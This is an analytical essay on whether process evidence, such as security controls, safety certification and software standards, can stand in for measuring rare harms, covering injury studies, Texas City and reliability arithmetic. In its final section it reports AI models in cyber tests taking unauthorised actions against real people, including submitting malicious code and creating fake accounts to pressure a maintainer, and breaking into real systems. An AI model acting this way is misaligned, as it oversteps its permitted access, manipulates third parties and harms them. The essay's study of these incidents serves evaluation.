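Detection bias affects some outcomes more than others. A firm can overlook a stolen database for months, but it will notice that its files are locked or that a large payment has gone to a stranger. Studies of ransomware claims are therefore less vulnerable to this bias than surveys of "attacks". Studies in which an outside company watches for malicious traffic avoid much of the problem because they don't depend on what the firm notices.

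### Studies with better comparisons

None of the 18 studies in Woods and Seymour's review was a randomised trial, but some researchers have found better methods than comparing firms with and without a control at a single point in time.

Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman (2017) followed 480 of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, for 294 days, using daily records from a security monitoring company. Firms with more open ports had more botnet activity, meaning traffic from computers that criminals had secretly taken over. Because outsiders recorded both the ports and the traffic, the result doesn't depend on firms noticing infections and reporting them honestly. Daily records also let researchers compare a firm with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as its industry. Other explanations remain possible, because a firm may open ports when it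 is expanding, and some malicious software opens ports itself. Botnet activity also doesn't always lead to a loss.

Another approach is to establish whether the control or the incident came first. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated the security investments US hospitals made before a breach from those they made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later. This suggests that when other studies find more breaches at organisations with more security, it is partly because organisations buy protection after an attack. Hospitals that invest early may still be better run in other ways that reduce breaches.

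Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to deal with both timing and selection in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, the source of the drop from 80% to 42% that Woods and Seymour's review reports for six easy controls. They used a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms and analysed the 993 that knew about security guidance published in June 2017. In a plain regression that adjusted for size, industry and other characteristics, each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of having had to handle an attack in the past year, and having all six easy controls was associated with a 9.5 point higher chance.

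They then used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many controls a firm has but affects incidents in no other way. Their choice was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guidance. The calculation works like this:

1. After adjustment, firms that had implemented the guidance had 1.24 more of the survey's 20 controls than the other firms. They were also 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six easy ones.
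2. The published coefficients imply that these firms were about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident.
3. If the number of controls explains that whole gap, each additional control reduces the risk by 5.8 ÷ 1.24 = 4.7 points.
4. If the six easy controls explain the whole gap, having all six reduces the risk by 5.8 ÷ 0.154 = 38 points.

Woods and Böhme's model would predict the reversal in sign if firms under heavy attack adopt more controls. But the 80% and 42% are estimates for the riskiest firms, derived from the last step, not rates observed in two groups of companies. Steps 3 and 4 also attribute the same gap to different factors, and their estimates disagree. Firms with all six easy controls had about five more controls in total than other firms, which by step 3 should reduce the risk by about 23 points rather than 38. The 38-point estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95%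 interval from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase.

The larger problem is with the instrument, implementing the guidance, which Gandal and colleagues interpret as a sign that a firm is vigilant. They assume that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading firms to adopt controls, but a vigilant firm would probably also configure those controls better and respond to warnings faster. Among firms with all six easy controls, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. The researchers attribute this difference to timing, since vigilant firms probably adopted their controls before the year in question. But the same controls could equally work better at vigilant firms, in which case the method overstates the effect of the controls alone.

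The outcome measure is also weak, because the survey counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm. The study is better evidence that a plain comparison can mislead than of how much the six controls help.

Cyber Essentials could provide a cleaner test. In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of users had first become certified mainly because government contracts required it. Because the requirement brought in firms that might not have volunteered, researchers could compare suppliers that the rule affected with similar suppliers that it didn't, before and after it took effect. Pye Tait considered such designs but chose the survey because it was quicker and the scheme had already been running for years.

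### Which controls have a credible causal case

The size of a ratio shows roughly how much confounding would be needed to explain it. A single hidden trait could account for a signal strength of 1.15 if it raised the risk of an incident somewhat and were somewhat more common in firms without the control. To account for hardening's 5.58, the trait would have to multiply the risk by at least 5.58 and be at least 5.58 times as common in firms without hardening. General neglect might be just strong enough, because only 4% of Marsh McLennan's clients lacked hardening and they may have been neglecting everything.

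Among controls that apply to a whole organisation, fast patching and closing unneeded routes into a network have the strongest case. Several data sets link them to fewer incidents or compromises, and attackers can't exploit a patched flaw or an unreachable service even if the firm is badly run in other ways. Woods and Seymour argue that it is reasonable to act on correlations backed by this kind of technical explanation, even without a trial.

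Patching can also achieve only a limited amount, because attackers only ever use about 5% of known software flaws. A firm gains little by rushing to fix the other 95%, so a rule that required firms to patch everything within a week could improve their scan scores more than their safety.

There is very strong evidence that MFA protects individual accounts. Meyer and colleagues' test on leaked passwords included only accounts that attackers had definitely tried to enter, so a difference in threat can't explain why MFA stopped 98.6% of the attempts. How much MFA reduces a whole firm's losses is much less certain. The causal evidence for staff training, incident rehearsals and most certificates is weaker still, because the organisations that adopt them are likely to be more careful in general.

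An insurer could test these explanations by recording how each incident began. If fast patching works as engineers expect, firms that patch quickly should have fewer break-ins through known flaws but about as many fraudulent invoices as other firms. If they have fewer of both, better management probably explains some of the difference.

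## Do management systems that reduce injuries also prevent disasters?

Workplace injuries are easier to study than cyberattacks, because many governments require employers to report them. Safety certificates are also dated, so researchers can compare the same workplace before and after it adopted a process that outsiders can check.

Much of this research concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for health and safety management systems introduced in 1999 and since replaced by ISO 45001. An outside auditor has confirmed that a certified employer has procedures for tasks such as identifying hazards, training staff and investigating accidents. Both standards require procedures but set no limit on the number of injuries.

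Most injuries in these studies are common, such as sprains, cuts and falls. Someone who assesses a refinery also needs to know how likely it is to explode. Evidence about falls helps estimate that likelihood only if falls and explosions share causes.

### Injuries before and after certification

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) links certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification companies to official injury records for individual US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. After certification, their cases fell by a further 20% relative to similar workplaces without a certificate.

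The researchers separated the two effects in four steps:

1. Estimate each workplace's chance of becoming certified from its characteristics.
2. Match each certified workplace with an uncertified one that had a similar chance.
3. Compare both groups' injuries over several years before and after the certification date.
4. Credit certification only with the difference between the two groups' changes, a method called difference-in-differences.

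Some invented figures, in cases per 1,000 workers a year, show how the last step works.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Uncertified workplaces | 48 | 45 | −6% |

The certified group had 17% fewer cases before certification, so certification can't explain that gap. If the group's cases had then fallen at the same rate as everyone else's, it would have ended with 37.5 per 1,000. It ended with 30, which is 20% fewer. A company choosing a supplier can use the full 33% gap in the "After" column, but a regulator that wants to make certification compulsory should expect a reduction of no more than 20%.

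Like other before-and-after comparisons, this one can't rule out the effect of another change around the time of certification. For example, a new manager might apply for the certificate and also replace dangerous machines. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts the number of certified workplaces at roughly 300 and calls the benefit conclusively proven. BSI sells certification, and a matched comparison can't conclusively prove a benefit.

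Certified employers might also be recording fewer injuries rather than preventing them. An employer can improve its figures by moving injured workers to light duties so they miss no days. The US results count against this explanation. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%, when they should have risen if employers were using transfers to hide injuries. Some employers may still have failed to record injuries at all.

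### Conflicting results elsewhere

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces already had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification and had 15% fewer three years after it, so certification seems to have made almost no difference to severe accidents.

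The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. If the two Danish estimates are independent, their margins of error allow for anything from an 18% fall to an 18% rise after certification. The US estimate has a margin of error too, so a true reduction of around 10% might fit both studies. Dyreborg and colleagues also suggest that some workplaces may have become safer while preparing for certification. If so, the standard did some good, but the improvement would have had to come at least two years before certification.

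In Canadian studies, the measured effect of safety certification depends heavily on which injuries researchers count. Several provinces run Certificate of Recognition programmes, in which employers volunteer for a safety audit. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones. Injuries that kept workers off work fell by 14% more at the certified firms. Disabling injuries, a wider category that also covers workers moved to modified duties, fell by only 3% more.

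Some certified firms may have brought injured workers back sooner instead of preventing their injuries. They had a financial reason to do so. McLeod's *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* reports that a certified firm could cut its insurance premium by up to 20% if it kept claim costs below a target. In Ontario, Macpherson and colleagues found that certified firms had a 28% greater reduction in lost-time injuries but no extra reduction in injuries without lost time. However, "high-impact" injuries, which are presumably harder to reclassify, also fell by 20% more, so some of the improvement was probably real.

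The older Ontario programme's benefit appeared only in construction. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026), a study of a newer Ontario programme, found a reduction among manufacturers but none among construction companies. Either the two programmes work very differently or some of these single-industry results are due to chance.

Audit scores are more informative than the certificate alone. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) describes an analysis of construction firms in British Columbia, where firms need 80% to pass the audit. Firms that scored 96% or more had clearly different injury rates from those that only just passed. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, especially those on incident investigation and on hazard assessment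 and control. This supports assessing how well a firm runs a process as well as whether it has one.

Several studies found no benefit, but they were less able to detect one. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed three certified and three uncertified companies from 1999 to 2009 and found no overall effect. At one certified company, the average yearly injury rate fell from 15.9 per 100 workers before certification to 4.9 afterwards. But the rate had already fallen in each of the two years before the certification year, so certification may not have caused the drop. Rates at the other two certified companies hardly changed. With only three certified companies, the study could easily have missed a 20% reduction.

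*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) found no significant difference in injuries or deaths between matched certified and uncertified workplaces in Korea. The study used a survey from a single year, so it couldn't show whether certified workplaces had improved.

Reviews have long been cautious about whether safety management systems work. *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) found 13 studies that met its quality criteria and rated only one highly. The results were mostly positive and none were negative, but the studies were too few, too weak and too different from each other to support a recommendation for or against the systems. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) covered 53 reviews published since 2015, only two of which focused on organisational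 and management measures. Many of the underlying studies used no objective measure of safety. Some measured what workers knew about safety but not whether injuries fell.

The large matched studies from the United States and Canada, published after Robson's 2007 review, make a modest benefit more likely than it seemed then. It is still unclear how large the benefit is, or how much of the apparent benefit comes from changes in what employers record.

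### Inspections chosen by lottery

None of these studies assigned certificates at random. California's safety regulator, however, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which allows a better test of whether outside checks prevent injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator didn't choose. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more.

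Employers couldn't volunteer for these inspections, so the result is much less open to selection bias than a study of certificates. But the researchers didn't have the list the regulator drew names from, so they had to find their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces they visited. For these reasons, a U.S. Department of Labor review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates its causal evidence as "moderate".

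A later study by the same three researchers had a true control group, because the federal safety regulator, OSHA, used a lottery to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The study compared workplaces that were chosen with those that were not, 13,251 in all. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that being chosen reduced injuries with days off work by 3% over about four years. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect.

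That 3% understates the effect of an actual visit. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and later inspected 24% of the others, a difference of 56 percentage points. Dividing 3% by 0.56 gives a rough effect of 5% per inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate of 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The researchers specified the analysis behind the 3% figure in advance, so they had less room to try several methods and choose a favourable result.

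Inspections therefore probably prevent some injuries, though perhaps only about one in twenty. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 review that Dyreborg also led, similarly found that enforcement works fairly consistently but has small effects. An inspector can look at a machine and penalise an employer for leaving it unguarded, so these findings are better evidence for outside checks that carry penalties than for certificates.

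### Fewer injuries, but not clearly fewer deaths

Hedlund (2014) studied how voluntary health and safety management systems relate to serious injury. The study surveyed manufacturers in South Africa's NOSA 5-Star scheme about 1997 to 1999, and 234 gave usable answers. It counted only deaths and permanently disabling injuries because employers can hide minor injuries more easily. NOSA's auditors scored firms on about 300 items, but a firm's star rating also depended on its recent number of lost-time injuries. The rating is therefore partly an outcome measure, which should make it better at identifying safe firms than an audit alone.

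| | Reported by rated firms | Expected at the national manufacturing rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | 107 | 419 | −74% |
| Deaths | 29 | 37.6 | −23% |

The difference in disabling injuries is too large to be due to chance, although firms with few stars were less likely to answer the survey. The difference in deaths could be due to chance. It also depends heavily on an elite group ranked above five stars, which had no deaths, compared with about six expected at the national rate. Firms couldn't gain or keep elite status if they had a death, so the group's lack of deaths is partly a result of the rules. Without this group, rated firms had 29 deaths, about 9% fewer than the 31.7 expected.

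Hedlund calls the ratings "a sound although imperfect predictor" of injury rates. That seems fair for disabling injuries, but the evidence on deaths is weak. Some firms also misled the auditors, as one would expect if they had adopted the system for show. One safety officer hid the deaths of two contractors by letting the firm's rating lapse until the deaths fell outside the period that auditors examined.

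*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), a Spanish study, found an even larger mismatch in a survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms averaged 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at other firms, and 0.8 serious accidents, compared with 1.3. Neither difference was statistically significant. But certified firms averaged 0.586 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, nearly 13 times the 0.046 at other firms.

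Certification probably didn't cause those deaths. It was more common in dangerous industries, and this comparison doesn't adjust for industry. The averages also appear to weight every firm equally, whatever its size. If so, a single death at a certified firm with ten workers would add 0.05 to the certified average, more than the whole average for uncertified firms. Still, a prediction, based on the minor accidents, that certified firms would have fewer deaths would have been wrong.

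South African mines used similar star ratings. Hedlund cites earlier research by Eisner and Leger, who found that recorded injuries fell at top-rated mines while death rates stayed level, and suspected that mines were reporting fewer injuries. A public inquiry in 1995 concluded that the ratings had lost credibility because very large disasters kept happening at highly rated mines. These disasters are weaker evidence against the ratings than they seem, because most mines had four or five stars by the late 1980s, so most disasters would have happened at highly rated mines even if the ratings were useful.

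Hedlund also describes a 2012 fire that killed at least 262 workers at a textile factory in Karachi. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received an SA8000 certificate, which covers health and safety among other working conditions. The emergency exits were locked and the windows were barred. A competent visitor could have seen both, so the disaster is better evidence that the audit was poor than that checking has limits.

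### Texas City

The best-documented case of good injury figures alongside poor control of a major hazard is BP's refinery in Texas City. On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit that makes a high-octane component of petrol. U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) investigators, who work for an independent federal agency, established the following sequence:

1. Operators kept a drain valve closed for over three hours while liquid flowed into a distillation tower.
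2. A faulty instrument showed less than nine feet of liquid in the tower, and falling. The true level was rising and reached 158 feet. A high-level alarm also malfunctioned.
3. The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented straight into the open air. About 7,600 gallons shot out of the top in under two minutes.
4. An idling truck ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people, all of them in or near work trailers, some of which stood as close as 121 feet to the drum.

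At the Board's urging, BP set up a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had significantly reduced personal injuries in the years before the review, but that all five refineries had serious weaknesses in process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions). BP had used injury rates as its main measure of process safety, and according to the panel, the improvement in those rates gave managers "a false sense of confidence" that they had the dangers under control.

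Other outcomes at the Texas City refinery were less reassuring than the injury rates. Over the previous 30 years, 23 workers had died at the site. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same drum eight times, and the refinery had investigated only three of those releases.

Texas City is therefore a strong argument against using injury rates to judge the risk of an explosion, but not against checking controls. Federal rules required BP to study whether the tower's pressure-relief system could cope with an emergency. BP couldn't produce any record of such a study, which was 13 years overdue by 2005. An outsider who had asked to see the study would have discovered that BP had no record of it, a problem that couldn't be seen in the injury rate. One of the Board's investigators said the accident probably would not have happened if the refinery had thoroughly followed the federal process-safety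 rules.

Some of the other paperwork would have misled an outsider. Supervisors knew the level instrument had problems but signed off equipment checks as if staff had done them. The refinery's maintenance software let people close a work order without making the repair. According to the panel, BP's audits focused on whether the legally required management systems existed, and BP doesn't appear to have used the audits to check whether those systems made its refineries safer.

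People who looked more closely gave BP plenty of warning. A 2002 study found serious concerns about a possible major accident at the Texas City refinery, and the refinery's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". But in 2004 BP's internal auditors also found common safety failings across 35 business units around the world. An assessor could tell from findings like these that BP was running high risks, but not which site would have a disaster or when.

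### Why falls and explosions need different controls

A slip, fall or vehicle accident usually hurts one person, and its causes are close to that person, such as a wet floor, a missing guardrail or the way they do the job. A refinery explosion begins with a release of dangerous material or energy, often because of corrosion, excess pressure or failed equipment. Preventing one depends on engineering, inspection, working alarms and careful control of changes to the plant. A campaign to make staff hold the handrail can prevent falls, but it doesn't improve any of these safeguards.

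Many safety programmes nevertheless assume that small and large accidents have the same causes. The South African star system drew on Herbert Heinrich, an American safety writer who argued in the 1930s that firms could prevent serious injuries by tackling the causes of minor ones. How far this works depends on the overlap between the causes:

reduction in disaster risk = reduction in ordinary accidents × share of disaster risk with the same causes

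Suppose a refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and a programme cuts ordinary accidents there by 20%. If explosions have all the same causes as ordinary accidents, the chance of an explosion also falls by 20%, to 1 in 1,250. If only a tenth of the explosion risk comes from shared causes, the chance falls by 2%, to about 1 in 1,020. Both figures assume that the programme reduces each shared cause equally.

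The programme could even increase the risk if it takes money and attention away from the equipment. The Board found that BP's attempts to improve safety at Texas City between 2002 and 2005 mostly concerned slips, falls and vehicle accidents, while process safety got worse.

Good management may still matter more for explosions than for falls, because a large explosion usually requires several safeguards to fail at once. If a dangerous plant start-up has five safeguards, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, all five will fail together once in 100,000 start-ups. If years of neglected maintenance raise each chance to 50%, all five will fail together once in 32. A fivefold increase in each safeguard's chance of failing therefore makes the disaster about 3,000 times more likely.

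Injury records wouldn't reveal this decline, because nobody gets hurt as long as one of the five safeguards works. At Texas City, nearly every start-up of the unit since 2000 had involved abnormally high liquid levels or other departures from procedure, and BP had investigated none of them.

### Indicators for leaks and explosions

Defenders of process evidence can reply that nobody has to judge explosion risk from injury rates, because process safety has its own indicators. The panel recommended that BP use both lagging indicators, which count past failures, and leading indicators, which measure the condition of safeguards before they fail.

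| | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging indicators | Injuries with time off work | Leaks, fires and emergency releases |
| Leading indicators | Unguarded machines, missing safety training | Overdue equipment inspections, untested alarms |

The panel and the Board both called for a common set of process-safety indicators for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010. Its four tiers run from serious releases down to how well a site maintains its safeguards and follows its own procedures.

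These indicators make engineering sense because a leak, unlike a sprained ankle, is one step in the sequence that leads to an explosion. Leaks and overdue inspections are also far more common than explosions, so a site can learn from them without waiting for a disaster. Texas City would have scored badly on both types of process-safety indicator, with eight releases from the same drum and a relief study 13 years late.

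There is much less evidence on whether sites that do well on such indicators later have fewer disasters. Rodriguez (2011), in *Impact of BP Baker Report*, asked safety staff and decision-makers in the chemical industry how the panel's report had affected safety. Their opinions can't establish whether explosions became less likely. A better test would follow many sites and check whether those with more overdue inspections later had more serious releases. Linking releases to explosions would still require engineering judgement.

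BP's experience suggests that measuring the right things isn't enough to prevent disasters. Between 2001 and 2003, the company increased its monitoring of leaks and overdue inspections, but the panel concluded that BP apparently didn't understand or accept what its process-safety data indicated about the risk of a major accident. As reports moved up the company, staff combined figures from different refineries, so senior refining managers didn't see separate results for each site. The panel also thought refineries were probably underreporting incidents and near misses.

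Process-safety indicators can also be wrong, like other paperwork. If a manager's bonus depends on the number of overdue repairs, and the software can close a work order without a repair, the manager can easily earn the bonus without fixing anything. Even an accurate count can mislead. The high-level alarm on the drum at Texas City failed to sound on the day of the explosion. Staff had been testing it with a method that contradicted the manufacturer's recommendations, but a count of completed alarm tests would still have included those tests.

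## Can outcomes be measured directly when serious harm is rare?

A refinery with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year has a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one. A refinery ten times as dangerous still has a 74% chance. An assessor who knows only that a site has gone 30 years without a major explosion can't tell which kind it is, which is one reason to look at overdue inspections and alarm tests instead.

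Sceptics would rather measure outcomes than trust process records, and they can when harm is common. Process evidence is attractive mainly when serious harm is too rare for assessors to measure its rate before they have to decide. An assessor who can observe more trials can measure the rate of rarer harms.

### What a clean record can establish

A trial could be an hour of flight, a year of insurance or one task given to an AI system. Suppose that each trial has the same chance p of an incident, and that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't affect another. The chance that n trials all pass without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

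(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

n × p ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n

If the true incident rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in n trials. An assessor who sees none can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

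| Trials without an incident | Upper limit on the rate | Time needed by one machine at an hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 342 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 342,000 years |

If one incident occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the incident rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the assessor would need about 4.7 million trials to establish a limit of one in a million.

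This arithmetic explains why a cyber insurer can't judge a firm by its own claims history. If a firm has had no claims in five years, the exact formula (3/n is too rough for so few trials) puts the upper limit on its claim rate at 45% a year, 30 times Coalition's average rate. But an insurer that sees 1,500 incidents among 100,000 customers knows the rate for the whole group to within about a tenth of a percentage point. To tell which customers are riskier, it needs other information, such as their revenue or controls.

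The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody notices every incident. If a monitor catches only a fraction s of incidents, the chance of a detected incident in each trial is s × p, and the limit rises to 3/(s × n), so missing half of all incidents doubles the limit.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

Ordinary injuries are far more common than explosions, but even they are too rare to give most companies a reliable score. American companies usually report the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge managers.

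Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed 15 years of monthly total recordable incident rates (TRIR) from ten construction companies. They fitted a model to each company's past rates, tested how well it predicted later ones, and concluded that TRIR is 96–98% random. A company needed more than 100 months of data before its past rate was much use for predicting its future rate.

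Each model looked for patterns in one company's own history, so that percentage doesn't mean that safe and dangerous companies have the same rate in the long run. A company whose safety never changed would show only random variation, however safe or dangerous it was. The paper also says its data covers 3.26 trillion hours of work, which is probably a mistake, because the ten companies would have had to employ about 109 million full-time workers between them.

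The argument against comparing companies doesn't depend on that data set, because it follows from the small number of injuries. Hallowell and colleagues give two imaginary examples:

| | Injuries | Hours worked | TRIR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| Company C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company B's recorded injury rate is nearly twice the other company's, but if both had the same underlying rate, B would still have at least seven of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, which would produce about 1,500 injuries.

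Studies of safety certificates avoid this problem by averaging over hundreds or thousands of workplaces, but a client choosing between two contractors can't do that. Hallowell and colleagues, who used the rate as an outcome measure in their earlier research, now advise against using it to compare companies or to judge whether a safety programme worked. They also found no association between the rate and deaths, though deaths are so rare that a real link could easily go undetected in ten companies' records.

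The paper recommends looking for measures of the safety system itself that companies can take much more often. This is an argument for process evidence, but the paper doesn't test whether any such measure predicts serious injuries.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced a harder version of the problem when computers began to control aircraft. US guidance for airliners calls for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with one system that just met it, would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

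Two 1993 papers argued that testing can't show that software meets such a target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. By the 3/n rule, a test with no failures would have to last three times as long to establish the target.

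Faster testing helps only in unusual cases. If a system receives one input a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Someone also has to check whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

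Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program in that experiment failed on 98% of inputs at first, and on fewer than 0.1% after engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

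Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a military-style command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 during testing. That less than fourfold improvement took nearly 12 times as much total testing. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and ruling that out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

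Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of getting through another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, where t₀ is the failure-free time, which agrees with the 3/n rule. An observer can be more confident only by starting with good reasons to expect the software to be reliable.

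A record of good process might seem to supply those reasons, but Littlewood and Strigini applied the same kind of arithmetic to it. Suppose a development method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all n of its previous projects. If the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 20 successes in 20 projects, there is still a 1 in 22 chance that the next project falls short. Reducing that to 1 in 1,000 would take 998 straight successes. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed each earlier success. For ultra-reliable software, that confirmation would take an enormous amount of operating time. Combining a good development record with a long test without failures helps, but not nearly enough.

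The most serious problem with relying on process evidence when outcomes are too rare to count is that showing a link between process and outcomes also requires outcome data. The way around this is to count something more common that engineers can connect with the disaster, such as leaks at refineries or minor faults in software.

### What aviation standards require instead

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178 from the US industry body RTCA, requires developers to plan, review, test and document their work, and to do more of this when a failure would be more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini quote a passage explaining that the standard's writers had hoped to set numerical limits on software errors, but found that no available method could verify with enough confidence that software met them.

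For the most critical software, developers must show that their tests exercise every condition in every decision, and that each condition can change the result on its own. This testing is very expensive, and researchers have struggled to establish how much it improves reliability.

Following the standard doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage on attempts to predict reliability from development records, such as how quickly testers find defects. The standard gives no guidance on these methods because their results did not justify confidence. An assessor therefore can't convert compliance into a number for calculating the risk of a crash.

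There is little direct evidence that stricter processes lead to fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini found little quantitative support for most development methods, despite strong claims for many of them. A company that builds many similar products can use its own records to predict how many defects the next one will have, but such records are rarely available across the industry. Aviation is especially hard to study because airliner software generally follows the same standard, which leaves no comparison group. Comparing the standard's stricter and looser levels wouldn't show whether strictness reduces failures either, since the levels apply to different functions.

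Some complex software has proved extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers established that reliability by watching many copies in use for years, and no one can tell from the record which practices produced it.

Measurement is still possible when the target is less extreme. UK nuclear guidance told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and to rely on separate safety systems for any further risk reduction. Showing that software meets this limit takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for software that has to act only in an emergency. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful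 case, and that where they can, those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) proposes that developers first state explicitly what their software will do and under what conditions, because no system is dependable in every respect. An assessor can't test a vague assurance that a team followed good practice.

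### Testing AI systems many times

AI models are much easier to test repeatedly than refineries, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Ten thousand copies could run three million one-hour trials in less than two weeks. For failures that happen once in a hundred or once in ten thousand tasks, an assessor may not need process evidence.

A few dozen trials can be enough to reveal a frequent failure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several models to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. It ran this test 122 times with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of the 10 involved Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment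 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of its runs, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Those figures are precise enough to show a serious problem, but they describe one challenge under permissive conditions. The challenge was about finding data, and the figures depended on AISI's security team noticing unusual transfers leaving its systems, which is how AISI discovered the attacks.

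Anthropic had a similar difficulty with four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a filter that flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

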